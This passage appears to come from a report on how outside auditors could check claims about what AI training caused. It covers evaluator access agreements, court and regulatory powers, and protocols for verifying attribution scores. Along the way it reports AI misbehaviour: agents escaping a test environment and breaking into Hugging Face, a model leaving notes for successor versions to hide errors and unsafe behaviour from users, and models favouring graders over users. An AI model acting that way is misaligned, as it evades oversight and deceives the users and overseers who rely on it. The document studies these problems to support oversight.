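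METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, worked in much the same way when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI let it query the final model and a "railfree" version through an API, showed it the raw chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes before it answers), and answered a written questionnaire. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its published account. An auditor with this access could measure how much a model flatters people but could not investigate why.

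METR had more direct access to the evidence when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025. METR says Anthropic shared some unredacted internal documents, answered written questions and let it interview key employees. With the same access, an auditor of the invented flattery claim could read the developer's analysis and question the people who did it. That might expose careless work, but the auditor would still be relying on the developer's account of its data.

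The public gets much less access. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scored OpenAI 0 on disclosure of how it acquires training data, because the company named only broad categories such as public internet text and information from partners.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint misses too much. A model may do harm inside the company before its release, and many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as on the model. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo therefore wants embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer, to have the same access as employees. It has also called for third-party "training-run assessments" of material including checkpoints, reinforcement-learning environments and reward signals. Attribution needs these records, among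 others, although Apollo's purpose is to detect scheming.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation of the breach. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

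Reuters reports that the original plan was for two days. The researchers noticed gaps in the transcripts of what the agents had done, and they received a more complete set only on their third and last visit. An auditor would find it harder to notice missing training data. A gap in a transcript is visible if an agent replies to a message that isn't there. But an attribution method ranks whatever examples it is given, so if the developer left out the most influential ones, the next most influential would move to the top.

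The researchers also had too much to read. Mother Jones quotes their admission that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgment they considered much worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. Attribution scores could reduce the reading, but setting up the software and running it on the developer's hardware would probably take most of a six-day visit, before anyone checked a score by retraining.

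METR and Redwood told Reuters that they had edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after comments from OpenAI, but that, apart from the redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. They also said that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. An auditor who needed a developer's invitation to check an attribution claim would have the same reason to be tactful.

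### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators at the leading developers, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR. Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, including training information, is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see that material and publish their conclusions.

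According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model architecture.

Two of these exclusions, customer data and architecture, could block attribution. Preference data may include users' conversations and ratings. If Anthropic counts the conversations it trains on as customer data, METR can't see the records most often suspected of causing flattery. METR also couldn't run EK-FAC or MAGIC without learning the architecture details Anthropic wants to hide. If Anthropic ran the calculation instead, METR would need another way to check that the scores were genuine.

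The exclusion for legally privileged information should matter less. Privilege protects lawyers' advice, such as a memo on whether Anthropic could lawfully use a dataset, but does not normally protect the dataset itself.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. METR is in the highest tier, with employee-like access and publication rights similar to the middle tier's. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, is also an evaluator. Anthropic says its partnerships with evaluators other than METR are at an early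 stage.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. The company's list of what assessors receive, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, includes "model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data". No other announced agreement has come as close to providing the inputs for attribution. However, OpenAI gives each assessor only what it thinks their evaluation needs, and each agreement covers much less than the full list.

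Apollo Research has the broadest access to training records. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that align and control them or their successors. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, the team can see relevant code and datasets, along with the results of reinforcement-learning runs and the available reasoning traces and rewards, and can query intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

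METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that let METR sample checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records from that run and set its own priorities within the agreed access. Mother Jones found a footnote in OpenAI's announcement stating that the assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR had written in October that independent experimenters should ideally have access to the codebase and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, including the training code.

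Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff will use a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and read raw chains of thought and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. It also says this is not comparable to employee-level access. Transluce can ask for more access and will publish what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. The two organizations plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

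Goodfire, which develops software for examining the internals of AI models, will study OpenAI's models during training. Its software may be the best suited to attribution because it analyses those internals and not just the models' answers. But OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience, and Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

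OpenAI promised Apollo "tools and compute" for independent testing, so Apollo might be able to negotiate an attribution run later, though it would probably need a new agreement. Query access to a checkpoint lets an auditor send it prompts, but TracIn and SOURCE need the checkpoint's gradients.

### Did training encourage subversion?

Apollo is assessing four claims, one of which is that training did not incentivise subversion. This resembles the invented developer's claim about flattery, except that it is about what training did *not* cause. According to UA.News, OpenAI has published findings that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

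Apollo could test part of this claim without attribution, because a developer can encourage subversion directly by rewarding it. Suppose the model fails a task and writes four reports, two that hide the failure and two that admit it. If the reports that hide it get a reward of 1 and the honest ones get 0, the average is 0.5. The GRPO rule then gives the dishonest reports a weight of +0.5 and the honest ones −0.5, so training pushes the model towards concealment. Anyone with the rollouts and the whole group's rewards can see this.

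Training might also encourage subversion without ever rewarding it. OpenAI rewarded creature words in only one personality setting, but the model's mentions of goblins spread beyond that setting. Similarly, a model rewarded for cheating on coding tests might become more likely to deceive its overseers in general, even if it never deceived them in a training rollout. A search for subversive rollouts would then find nothing, but attribution, if it worked, would find the coding rollouts because they moved the weights toward deception.

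To try this, Apollo would choose a measure such as the probability that the model writes one of those notes to its successors. It would compare checkpoints to find when the probability rose, then compute how much each rollout from that period contributed. Tests by Lee and colleagues suggest that attribution can be accurate over windows of about 100 steps, but they used small models and didn't cover reinforcement learning. Apollo may already have enough access to find when the probability rose. In earlier work with OpenAI, it found that as reinforcement learning progressed, models increasingly favoured what their graders would reward over what users had asked for. That work didn't identify the rollouts responsible. To do that, Apollo would need gradients and preferably the optimizer state.

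Apollo's agreement also covers only "relevant" training data. Attribution is meant to find out which data is relevant, so a developer that chose the data in advance would partly determine the result. OpenAI could in good faith hand over every rollout that mentions monitoring or shutdown and leave out the coding tasks that caused the misbehavior.

Checking a claim that something didn't happen also requires evidence from all of training. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December, less than three weeks after the announcement, that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo considers these limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety research group, said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching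 a definitive result. That seems right for this claim, though Apollo could still disprove the claim by finding one clear case of rewarded subversion.

METR's agreement covers a whole run but only through samples, which limits what METR can rule out. If a random sample of n rollouts contains no subversion, the true rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/n. A sample of 3,000 clean rollouts would put the rate below about 0.1%, but a run of 10 million rollouts could still contain up to about 10,000 bad ones, five times the 2,000 examples blamed in the flattery case. This bound holds only if the sample is random, so METR, not OpenAI, would have to draw it.

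TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports Apollo's view that an independent evaluation needs all the relevant data, logs and documents, even where a developer would prefer to hide unfavourable information. As an example, it cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, which has tested whether models resist being shut down. He argues that without training data and logs, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer trained a model to do well on that test. His question is easier than attribution, because searching the corpus for the test or close copies of it would largely answer it.

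### Who decides what evaluators publish

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Reuters, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, reported that as of 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator from working at two developers at once.

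Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports, but that it redacts confidential information as standard practice and lets evaluators disclose any major redactions. A contract that Reuters saw was stricter and could bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

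METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models shows how redaction can limit the evidence available to the public. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR reviewed internal data over about 11 weeks, separately from the embedded team's work. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also estimated how much of the acceleration came from computing power, data and better algorithms. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR said the public therefore had to rely on its judgment more than it considered ideal.

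Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to progress faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a good reason to hide the causes of faster progress, but it would be a much weaker reason to hide the causes of flattery, since few rivals want their models to flatter users more. However, a full set of attribution scores would also show which data made the model better at its work, and a developer could fairly ask to redact those scores.

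Redaction weakens an attribution report more than most others, because the evidence consists mainly of training examples. Without them, readers would see the number of influential records, perhaps their general type, and the auditor's opinion. As a partial remedy, Transluce has negotiated for its complete findings to go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI can still redact non-public information from Transluce's public report, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models.

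Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. If an engineer told Apollo that someone had removed a dataset halfway through a run, Apollo couldn't report it without OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence such as a log, even though the removal would change how to interpret the attribution scores.

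Critics argue that such terms leave the developer in charge. Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that assessors have narrow scopes and cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, argued that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI set different terms for each assessor.

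More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The published terms are better than those Reuters described in early October, because Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and OpenAI's assessors can say when redactions have affected their conclusions. But even when readers are told that evidence is missing, they still can't check the conclusion.

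### Inspection under court order

A court can order a developer to produce evidence it would not show voluntarily. In September 2024, in the California copyright case *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, OpenAI agreed on an inspection protocol with the authors suing it. The authors' lawyers and experts could examine training data in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a computer without internet access. They had to sign a confidentiality agreement, show identification and sign a visitors' log, and they could not bring in phones, cameras or their own computers. They could take notes but not copy the training data.

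These rules suit a search for a particular book, but they don't provide for loading model weights alongside the text or running a calculation that might take days on many processors. However, OpenAI accepted that opposing lawyers could examine its training data without taking a copy away, which answers one objection to giving auditors access to a corpus.

The *New York Times* case against OpenAI shows what can go wrong when outsiders work on the developer's machines. OpenAI supplied two virtual machines, on which the newspapers' experts searched the data with their own programs. In November 2024 the newspapers' lawyers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours on this when OpenAI engineers erased the programs and search results on one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the folder structure and file names. The lawyers said that without these they could not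 use the results to determine where OpenAI had used the newspapers' articles in building its models. They also said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the plaintiffs had requested, and denied that any files were lost.

File names and folders can be the only link between a passage and a model trained on it. An attribution auditor would need to keep copies of the scores, code and provenance records where the developer couldn't delete them, but the *Tremblay* rules would prevent this for anything containing training text.

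Court access is also narrow in purpose, because American judges limit it to evidence that is relevant and proportionate to the dispute. A copyright plaintiff has little reason to ask what effect a book had on the model. Protective orders usually stop experts from using their findings outside the case, so the public may learn nothing from an inspection unless the evidence comes out in a filing or at trial.

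### What regulators can demand

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to examine general-purpose models under two articles of the EU's AI Act. Article 91 lets it request the technical documentation that developers must keep, along with any other information it needs to judge whether they are complying with the Act. The documentation must cover the type and origin of the training data, the number of data points, and how the developer obtained, selected and cleaned the data.

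If that information is insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these models, to evaluate the model itself. The office can also do so to investigate systemic risks (dangers serious enough to affect the EU as a whole). The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can fine providers that refuse access or supply misleading information up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

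These powers might cover attribution. A service that returned gradients could count as "further appropriate technical means", and the Commission could ask for training records under Article 91. But Article 92 mentions the model and its source code, not the training data. Article 74 gives national authorities full access to training datasets for high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. A developer could argue that lawmakers would have used the same wording in Article 92 if they had meant to grant the same access. The Commission could reply that Article 91 covers any information it needs.

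The Commission must also state a legal purpose for each request. The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists loss of control over a model among the systemic risks, so the Commission could more easily justify an inquiry into subversion than one into flattery. It cannot obtain a checkpoint that the developer has already deleted.

American state and local laws give outsiders less access. New York City requires independent bias audits of hiring software, but auditors need only the software's results to compare how often it selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents, but it doesn't give outside auditors access to training data. Goyal and colleagues note that even the Hugging Face breach didn't trigger mandatory reporting, because the law defines a critical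 incident narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation. The state's training-data law, AB 2013, requires only a public summary of the data.

California may learn more through its lawsuit against OpenAI. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general sued in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A state suing over a model's behaviour has more reason than an author to ask what training caused it. If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, the state could seek checkpoints, reward records and logs, and a judge would have to decide how much of that it needs.

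The table sets these arrangements against the inputs for attribution. "Not listed" means that the announced terms do not mention the item.

| Arrangement | Duration | Training data | Models and checkpoints | Training code | Optimizer state, gradients, data order | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, after the Hugging Face breach | Six days | Not listed; agents' transcripts only | No queries to the main model | Not listed | Not listed | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
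| METR's study of Anthropic's pace | About 11 weeks | Not listed | Benchmark scores for unreleased models | Not listed | Not listed | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
| METR team inside Anthropic | From October 2026 | Not listed; customer data excluded | Internal systems; architecture excluded | Not listed | Not listed | No veto; narrow redactions |
| Apollo inside OpenAI | Four months | "Relevant" datasets, rollouts and rewards | Queries to selected models and checkpoints | "Relevant" code | Not listed | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
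| METR inside OpenAI | Not listed | Sampled rollouts from one run | Sampled checkpoints from that run | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Transluce inside OpenAI | Six weeks | Transcripts from training runs | A handful of models | Not listed | Not listed | OpenAI can redact; nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire inside OpenAI | Not listed | Not listed | Model internals during training | Not listed | Not listed | Some findings, after OpenAI's own researchers |
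| Authors' experts in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* | During the lawsuit | Inspection on site, without copying | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Confidentiality agreement |
| European Commission, Articles 91 and 92 | Set in each request | Documentation and other necessary information | APIs or other technical means | Source code | Not listed | Commission, bound by confidentiality rules |

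## Can an auditor trust attribution queries that the developer runs?

A developer that won't give outsiders access to its corpus or gradients can still offer to run attribution queries itself. The auditor specifies the calculation, and the developer carries it out on its own machines and sends back the result. This answers most objections about privacy, trade secrets and theft, because only scores and a few examples leave the company. But the company under audit then produces the evidence, so the auditor can rely on it only to the extent that they can rerun parts of the work. They may be able to rerun much of the work for one fine-tuning stage, but very little of it for the whole training run of a leading model.

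### A query from start to finish

Take the invented developer that blames 2,000 preference examples for its model's flattery. Before the developer computes anything, the auditor has to fix:

- The behaviour: perhaps 500 prompts that invite flattery, with grading instructions that turn each answer into a number.
- The method: the software version, the way it approximates the curvature, and every setting, or at least a rule for choosing the settings. "Influence functions" alone is too vague.
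- The scope: which datasets the software has to score, with the number of records in each. For this claim the scope has to include the supervised fine-tuning data as well as the preference data.
- The output: for example, the total score of each dataset, the 200 highest-scoring examples with names masked, and the scores of 1,000 examples that the auditor picks at random. Without the random sample, the auditor can't tell how far the top 200 stand out from ordinary data.

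The auditor tests the code on a small open model, using made-up data in the developer's format. The developer's engineers read the code to check that it sends out only the agreed output, run it, and return the results after checking them for personal data and secrets. A useful result might be that the blamed examples account for 40% of the total score and a fine-tuning dataset the developer never mentioned accounts for another 35%.

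### A trial on a private corpus

Two nonprofits have tried most of these steps, though not with attribution. In OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, EleutherAI, an AI research group, played the developer and hosted a private training set of just over 200,000 documents. OpenMined supplied PySyft, its open-source software for analysing data that the owner won't hand over. Some of the documents came from public collections, and the rest came from a non-public set that the UK's AI Safety Institute supplied, with a lot of text about three fairly harmless biological agents that stood in for dangerous ones. The evaluator wanted to know whether the training set contained information about the three agents.

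The evaluator received mock data with the same structure as the real data but none of its contents, wrote a search program, tested it on the mock data and submitted it. EleutherAI reviewed the program and ran it on the real documents. The search used TF-IDF, which ranks documents by how often they use the search terms, giving more weight to rare terms. It flagged about 60 documents, which EleutherAI read, releasing only a summary.

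| Search term | Share of the corpus returned | Returned documents that were relevant | Relevant documents that the search found |
|---|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 0.01% | 79% | 79% |
| RSV | 0.03% | 11% | 60% |
| influenza | 0.03% | 21% | 57% |

The trial showed that an outsider can write their own program and get an answer from a corpus they can't read, while the owner vets both the program and the answer. It also showed how hard it is to judge such an answer. The organisers could fill in the last two columns only because they already knew which documents were about the agents. An auditor of a commercial corpus wouldn't know which documents were relevant. OpenMined concluded that evaluators need to measure how well their method works before they run it remotely.

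The trial didn't involve a model, so it didn't test whether a developer would run gradient calculations for an outsider. OpenMined lists gradients and weights as future work. The evaluator also couldn't confirm that the program had run unchanged on the promised data, and EleutherAI writes that this kind of checking still has to be developed. The lack of verification mattered little between two nonprofits working together. But EleutherAI could withhold sensitive documents during the inspection step, and a less scrupulous host could use the same step to withhold embarrassing ones.

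### Where the answer can go wrong

A developer has to read the query to run it, so it learns what the auditor suspects. It could prepare its next model for those 500 prompts, as Bucknall and colleagues warn. It also learns which results would embarrass it before it produces them. An auditor could hide the real question among decoys by asking about flattery, verbosity and refusals in the same request. This is only a suggestion, and the extra computation it requires depends on the method. Each added behaviour requires fairly little with influence functions, but MAGIC needs a separate replay for each one.

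| What the developer does | In the flattery case | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Omits part of the corpus | Leaves out a fine-tuning dataset that also taught flattery | A complete-looking ranking with the 2,000 examples at the top |
| Uses another model | Runs the query on an older or smaller version | Plausible scores for a model that customers don't use |
| Picks a convenient method | Tries several and reports the one that puts most blame on the 2,000 examples | A correct calculation |
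| Alters the scores | Lowers the scores of data from a supplier it wants to protect | Numbers in the usual range |

Omissions and mix-ups can also happen by accident, if an engineer points the software at the wrong folder. To catch them, an auditor needs proof that the corpus and model are the real ones, and even a carefully written query can't provide it.

A developer's choice of a convenient method is hard to object to, because the developer may carry out every step of the calculation honestly. In their November 2026 comparison of 12 methods, Schoenegger and Roth warn that people acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. They tested how accurately one method's scores predict which of two training examples another method ranks higher, where random guessing would score 0.5. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only for methods of the same kind, such as two that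 both use gradients. For methods of different kinds, it exceeded 0.65 only when word overlap was paired with text embeddings.

Even two gradient methods can produce very different rankings. Simple gradient similarity and influence functions had negligible rank correlation, although the pairs did well on the prediction test. This can happen because the test counts it as a success when one method's order is the reverse of the other's. A developer could therefore truthfully say it used a gradient method and still have had very different rankings to choose from.

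The developer could also get different rankings from the same method by changing its settings. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, varied the settings of several common methods and measured the LDS for each setting with 50 retrained models. One setting is regularisation, a small constant that the software adds to the curvature matrix so that it can invert the matrix safely. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS for one version of influence functions.

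The choice of this constant can change which training example looks like the main cause of a behavior. Suppose a model has two weights, with a curvature of 1 for the first and 0.01 for the second, and flattery rises equally fast with either. Training example A has a gradient of 1 on the first weight only, and example B has a gradient of 0.015 on the second only. Each example's score is its gradient divided by the sum of the curvature and the constant. With a constant of 0.0001, A scores 1.00 and B scores 1.49, so B looks like the main cause. With a constant of 0.01, A scores 0.99 and B scores 0.75, so A does.

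The auditor can't demand the best settings, because they varied with the model and dataset, and finding them normally takes hundreds of retrainings. Wang, Deng and colleagues offer a rule for choosing the regularisation without retraining, and it worked across several small benchmarks. An auditor could write that rule into the query. Whatever rule the auditor chooses has to be in place before the developer sees any scores.

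A developer can also manipulate attribution during training, before an auditor runs any queries. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) shows that someone who controls training can produce a model with nearly the same accuracy but different influence scores, chosen to suit them. The influence calculation in the experiments was correct, so rerunning it would not have exposed the manipulation. The models were small linear classifiers, and the result may not carry over to language models. The developer would also have to manipulate the product itself or pass off a manipulated copy as the product. An auditor who can match the queried model to the one on sale can block the second route, which is easier.

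### Why a low prediction error is not enough

Karchmer and colleagues designed a way for an auditor with modest computing power to check scores from a developer with far more. In the obvious check, as in LDS, the auditor retrains on random subsets of the data and compares the results with what the scores predict. But this check uses the average squared difference, called the prediction error, instead of a rank correlation. The number of models the auditor must train depends on the precision they want, not on the size of the corpus.

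An auditor who measures only the error of a developer's scores can't tell whether the developer has altered them. In Karchmer and colleagues' example, a developer halves its scores to cut its royalty bill, which raises the error from 0.022 to 0.22. But an error of 0.22 could also be the lowest that any set of scores can achieve.

The example of four data groups in the methods section shows how that can happen. The behaviour appears, and counts as 1, when the training data include at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. Otherwise it counts as 0. No sum of one score per group can reproduce that rule. Over all 16 combinations of groups, the best possible scores, with a constant added, have an error of about 0.105, and halving those scores raises the error to about 0.141. An auditor who measured 0.141 without knowing the rule would have no reason to suspect that the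 scores had been altered.

Karchmer and colleagues therefore check how far the error is above the lowest error that any scores could achieve. It sounds as though the auditor would have to find the best scores to know their error, which would mean doing the developer's work over again. An earlier result by other researchers avoids this. The auditor trains models on pairs of subsets that overlap to a chosen degree ρ, where 1 means that the two subsets are identical and 0 that they are independent. For each pair, the auditor multiplies the behaviours of the two models, and h(ρ) is the average of these products. It equals:

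h(ρ) = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + …

B₀ comes from the average behaviour, B₁ from the separate effects of single examples, B₂ from pairs of examples acting together, and so on. Scores assigned to each example separately can capture only B₀ and B₁, so their lowest possible error is h(1) − B₀ − B₁. The auditor estimates h at a few values of ρ close to zero, fits a curve to get B₀ and B₁, and estimates h(1) separately. In the four-group case, h(1) is 0.5625, B₀ is 0.316 and B₁ is 0.141, so the lowest possible error is 0.105.

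### The interactive protocol

The protocol's two guarantees both depend on a tolerance ε, the excess error the auditor will accept, and a failure probability δ.

- Completeness: if both sides follow the protocol, then with probability at least 1 − δ the auditor ends up with scores whose error is within ε of the lowest possible.
- Soundness: if the developer cheats in any way, even with unlimited computing power, the probability that the auditor accepts scores worse than that is at most δ.

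An auditor could keep both promises without the developer's help, but estimating the lowest possible error takes about 1/ε³ training runs. Karchmer and colleagues move most of that work to the developer and have the auditor check a sample of it, which they call spot-checking:

1. The auditor draws about 1/ε³ random subsets of the training data, gives each a random seed, and sends the list to the developer. The auditor secretly marks about 1/ε² of them.
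2. The developer computes its attribution scores, trains a model on every subset in the list with the given seed, and sends back the scores and all the models' weights.
3. The auditor retrains the marked models. If any of them differs from the developer's version, the auditor stops and rejects the scores.
4. The auditor uses the developer's models to estimate the lowest possible error.
5. The auditor draws about 1/ε² new subsets that the developer has never seen, trains a model on each, and measures the error of the developer's scores.
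6. The auditor accepts the scores if their error is at most ε/2 above the estimate from step 4.

Spot-checking works because a developer that fakes many models will probably be caught, and one that fakes only a few gains almost nothing. For example, ε = 0.1 means 1,000 models and 100 checks, ignoring constants. If the developer fakes 100 models, the chance that the checks miss them all is less than 1 in 30,000. If it fakes only 10, the checks miss them all about 35% of the time, but Karchmer and colleagues prove that so few false models barely change the estimate in step 4.

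The check in step 3 assumes that the same data and seed always produce the same model. Training on many processors at once often gives slightly different weights each time, so the auditor may have to compare the models' outputs and allow small differences. A cheating developer could then pass the check if its cheating changed the outputs by no more than the allowed amount.

| Tolerance ε | Models the auditor trains (1/ε²) | Models the developer trains (1/ε³) |
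|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 8,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

These figures ignore constants and the effect of δ. The figures in the auditor's column are the same for a thousand training examples as for a trillion, and they grow only slowly as the auditor checks more behaviours at once. The developer also has to compute the scores, which takes more work as the corpus grows.

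In Karchmer and colleagues' example, the halved scores have an error 0.198 above the lowest error, so a tolerance of 0.1 is enough to catch them. In the four-group case, halving adds only 0.035, and the auditor would need to train about 800 models to be sure of catching it.

### Why the protocol is out of reach for a frontier model

Each of these models requires a complete training run, which Bucknall and colleagues put at tens of millions of dollars. At that price, 100 runs would cost more than a billion dollars and the developer's 1,000 runs ten times as much, which no auditor could afford and no developer would agree to.

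The protocol also assumes that both sides have the same training set, architecture and training method. An auditor who retrains models needs the corpus, even though developer-run queries were supposed to avoid sharing it. The developer would have to hand it over, along with the weights of 1,000 related models, or let the auditor train on hardware in the developer's offices. Even then, the protocol checks the scores against the training set the two sides agreed on, which may not be the one used to train the product.

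An honest developer could also fail the test. Few developers would compute scores by retraining, and Karchmer and colleagues warn that if the developer's approximation is poor, the auditor may reject its scores even though nobody cheated. Raising ε to allow for this also gives a dishonest developer more room to manipulate its scores.

The guarantee is weakest for claims like the one in the flattery case. Suppose again that the 2,000 examples raise the flattery rate by 0.0001 each, or 20 percentage points altogether, and that the developer reports a score of zero for all of them. Nearly every random half of the data contains about 1,000 of these examples, so the false report adds only about 0.000005 to the error. An ε small enough to catch that would require an impractical number of training runs. If the protocol treated the 2,000 examples as a single unit, present or absent together, the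 false report would add 0.01 to the error, and catching it would still take 10,000 training runs. The protocol is better suited to royalties, where the whole list of scores matters, than to a claim about one named group.

A cryptographic proof that the developer ran the agreed program would not be enough either. Karchmer and colleagues point out that such a proof adds a great deal of computation, and that a correctly executed program can still produce bad scores from poor inputs. *ZK-Value* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system for data marketplaces that uses zero-knowledge proofs to show, without revealing the data, that scores follow from data the parties fixed in advance. Producing a proof takes seconds to minutes, and checking it takes less than 4.6 seconds. But the system scores data by how closely it resembles the buyer's test examples in classification tasks, not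 by its effect on a language model. For an auditor asking about flattery, the proof would show that the similarity scores were calculated correctly, but not whether the training data made the model more flattering.

The protocol becomes feasible for a fine-tuning stage on a small model. The two sides start from the checkpoint just before that stage, so each "training run" only repeats the stage. Quirke and colleagues ran 400 fine-tunings of GPT-2 to grade four attribution methods, which is about as many as an auditor would need at ε = 0.05. The result would cover only that stage, so it could not show that the model already flattered people before preference training, as the models Yang and colleagues studied did.

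### Removing the blamed data and retraining

An auditor can test a claim about one named group of examples without attribution scores by rerunning the training stage without that group. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) describes such a test on the preference-training stage of OLMo 2, a language model whose makers publish its data and checkpoints. After that stage, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless formatting instruction. Xiao and Aranguri ranked all 378,341 preference pairs by how closely the difference between the model's internal representations of the preferred and rejected answers matched the change in its behaviour. Rerunning the stage without the top 30,000 pairs reduced harmful answers by 63%, and rerunning it with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in those pairs reduced them by 78%.

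Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with Xiao and Aranguri's method, $320 with the gradient method LESS, and $500 with a language model as the judge. A small nonprofit could afford any of these, but it could not easily get the starting checkpoint and the preference data. Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo 2 because they knew of no other recent, competitive open models whose makers release both. Aranguri works at Goodfire, one of the four assessors that OpenAI has let in, so at least one assessor has a researcher who has done this kind of attribution on an open model.

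A fair test of the invented claim requires running the stage three times: once with all the data, once without the 2,000 blamed examples, and once without 2,000 examples chosen at random. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) makes a similar comparison on a model with 1.5 billion weights that was taught, through reinforcement learning, to answer one nonsense word with another. Removing the rewarded rollouts cut the share of test prompts that produced the second word by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 in three runs. Removing the same number of other rollouts did not change that share in any run.

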